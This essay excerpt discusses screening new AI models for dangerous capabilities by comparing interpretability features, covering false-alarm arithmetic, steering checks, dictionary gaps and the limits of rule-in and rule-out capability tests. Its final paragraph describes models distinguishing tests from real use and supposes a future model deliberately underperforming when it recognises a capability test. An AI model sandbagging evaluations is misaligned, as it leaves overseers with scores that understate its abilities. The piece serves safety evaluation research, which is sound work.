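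The screen wrongly flags 2 percent of the 6,545 harmless features, or 131, so the reviewer receives 135 alarms. Only four are real, or about 3 percent, even though the screen caught most of the harmful features and correctly cleared 98 percent of the harmless ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would leave about 13 false alarms, and almost a quarter of all alarms would be real.

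These numbers are made up, but a laboratory could manage 135 alarms. The reviewer could steer the model with each flagged feature. If steering confirmed all four real features and wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the others, 11 would remain, and more than a third of those would be real. The fifth important feature would still be missing.

The number of alarms is almost useless for judging whether the model is dangerous, because the same screen would raise 131 alarms instead of 135 if there were no important features. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls for this reason, and a version of the model with some harmless extra training could serve as one.

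Steering works as a second stage when the worry is a disposition, since a few prompts may be enough to show it. A skill is harder to confirm. If the flagged feature seems to concern breaking into networks, someone still has to test whether the model can break into one, and the screen was supposed to make that kind of test less necessary.

### Dangers that would leave no new concept

A model can also become more capable without learning many new concepts. Reinforcement learning seems to make models better at mathematics while adding few new features, and a dangerous skill might develop the same way. A model may already have separate concepts for finding flaws in software, gaining higher privileges and moving between computers. If further training makes it better at combining them and at recovering from mistakes, it could become a much more capable attacker without gaining any feature that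 a reviewer would recognise as new.

Another problem is that a dictionary trained on web pages and ordinary conversations may have few useful features for the details of a hazardous subject such as virology. When a model reads about that subject, the dictionary would have to describe the model's activations with features that represent other things.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what happens then. The researchers trained a small model and its autoencoders on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more features became active, many of them apparently unrelated to the text. Adding typos to exam questions also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B.

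The comparison with hazardous subjects is imperfect because the small model had never seen typos either, whereas a dangerous model would know its subject well. Still, a reviewer who sees strange new features on unfamiliar text should first suspect that the dictionary is the cause. Adding hazardous text to the dictionary's training data would help, but the reviewer would have to know in advance which subjects to include.

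Comparing concepts also requires the activations of both models. A company has them for its own models, and anyone can get them for models with published weights. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't use these methods, but they can still compare the two models' answers. A company also can't use these methods to compare its new model with a competitor's closed one.

### Ordinary capability tests

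Developers' published judgements about a model's dangerous skills rely heavily on how it performs in tests. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic divides these tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A poor score on a rule-out test shows that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Rule-in tests are harder, and a high score on one is evidence that the model has the capability.

Rule-out tests stop being informative once models pass them. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability to automate a junior researcher's work. Anthropic therefore also had to rely on less exact evidence, including a survey of 18 employees who had used the model in their own research. None of them thought it could automate a junior researcher's work.

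Even a good test score doesn't show how much harm someone could do with the model. CSIS argues that tests should measure how much a model helps a particular kind of person cause a particular harm. In one study it cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus if they used an advanced model and not just the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the practical work.

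In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That judgement depends on what people can achieve with the model's help, so a list of features can't support it. A list without any worrying features can't rule out a capability either, since the dictionary may have missed it.

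Features can still help people design and interpret capability tests. If a comparison turned up an unexpected feature for, say, disabling security software, the developer could write a test for that skill. Features can also show when a model treats a test differently from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. If a future model performed worse whenever it recognised a capability test, its scores would understate what it can do. Testers could check for this by rerunning the test with the relevant features suppressed.
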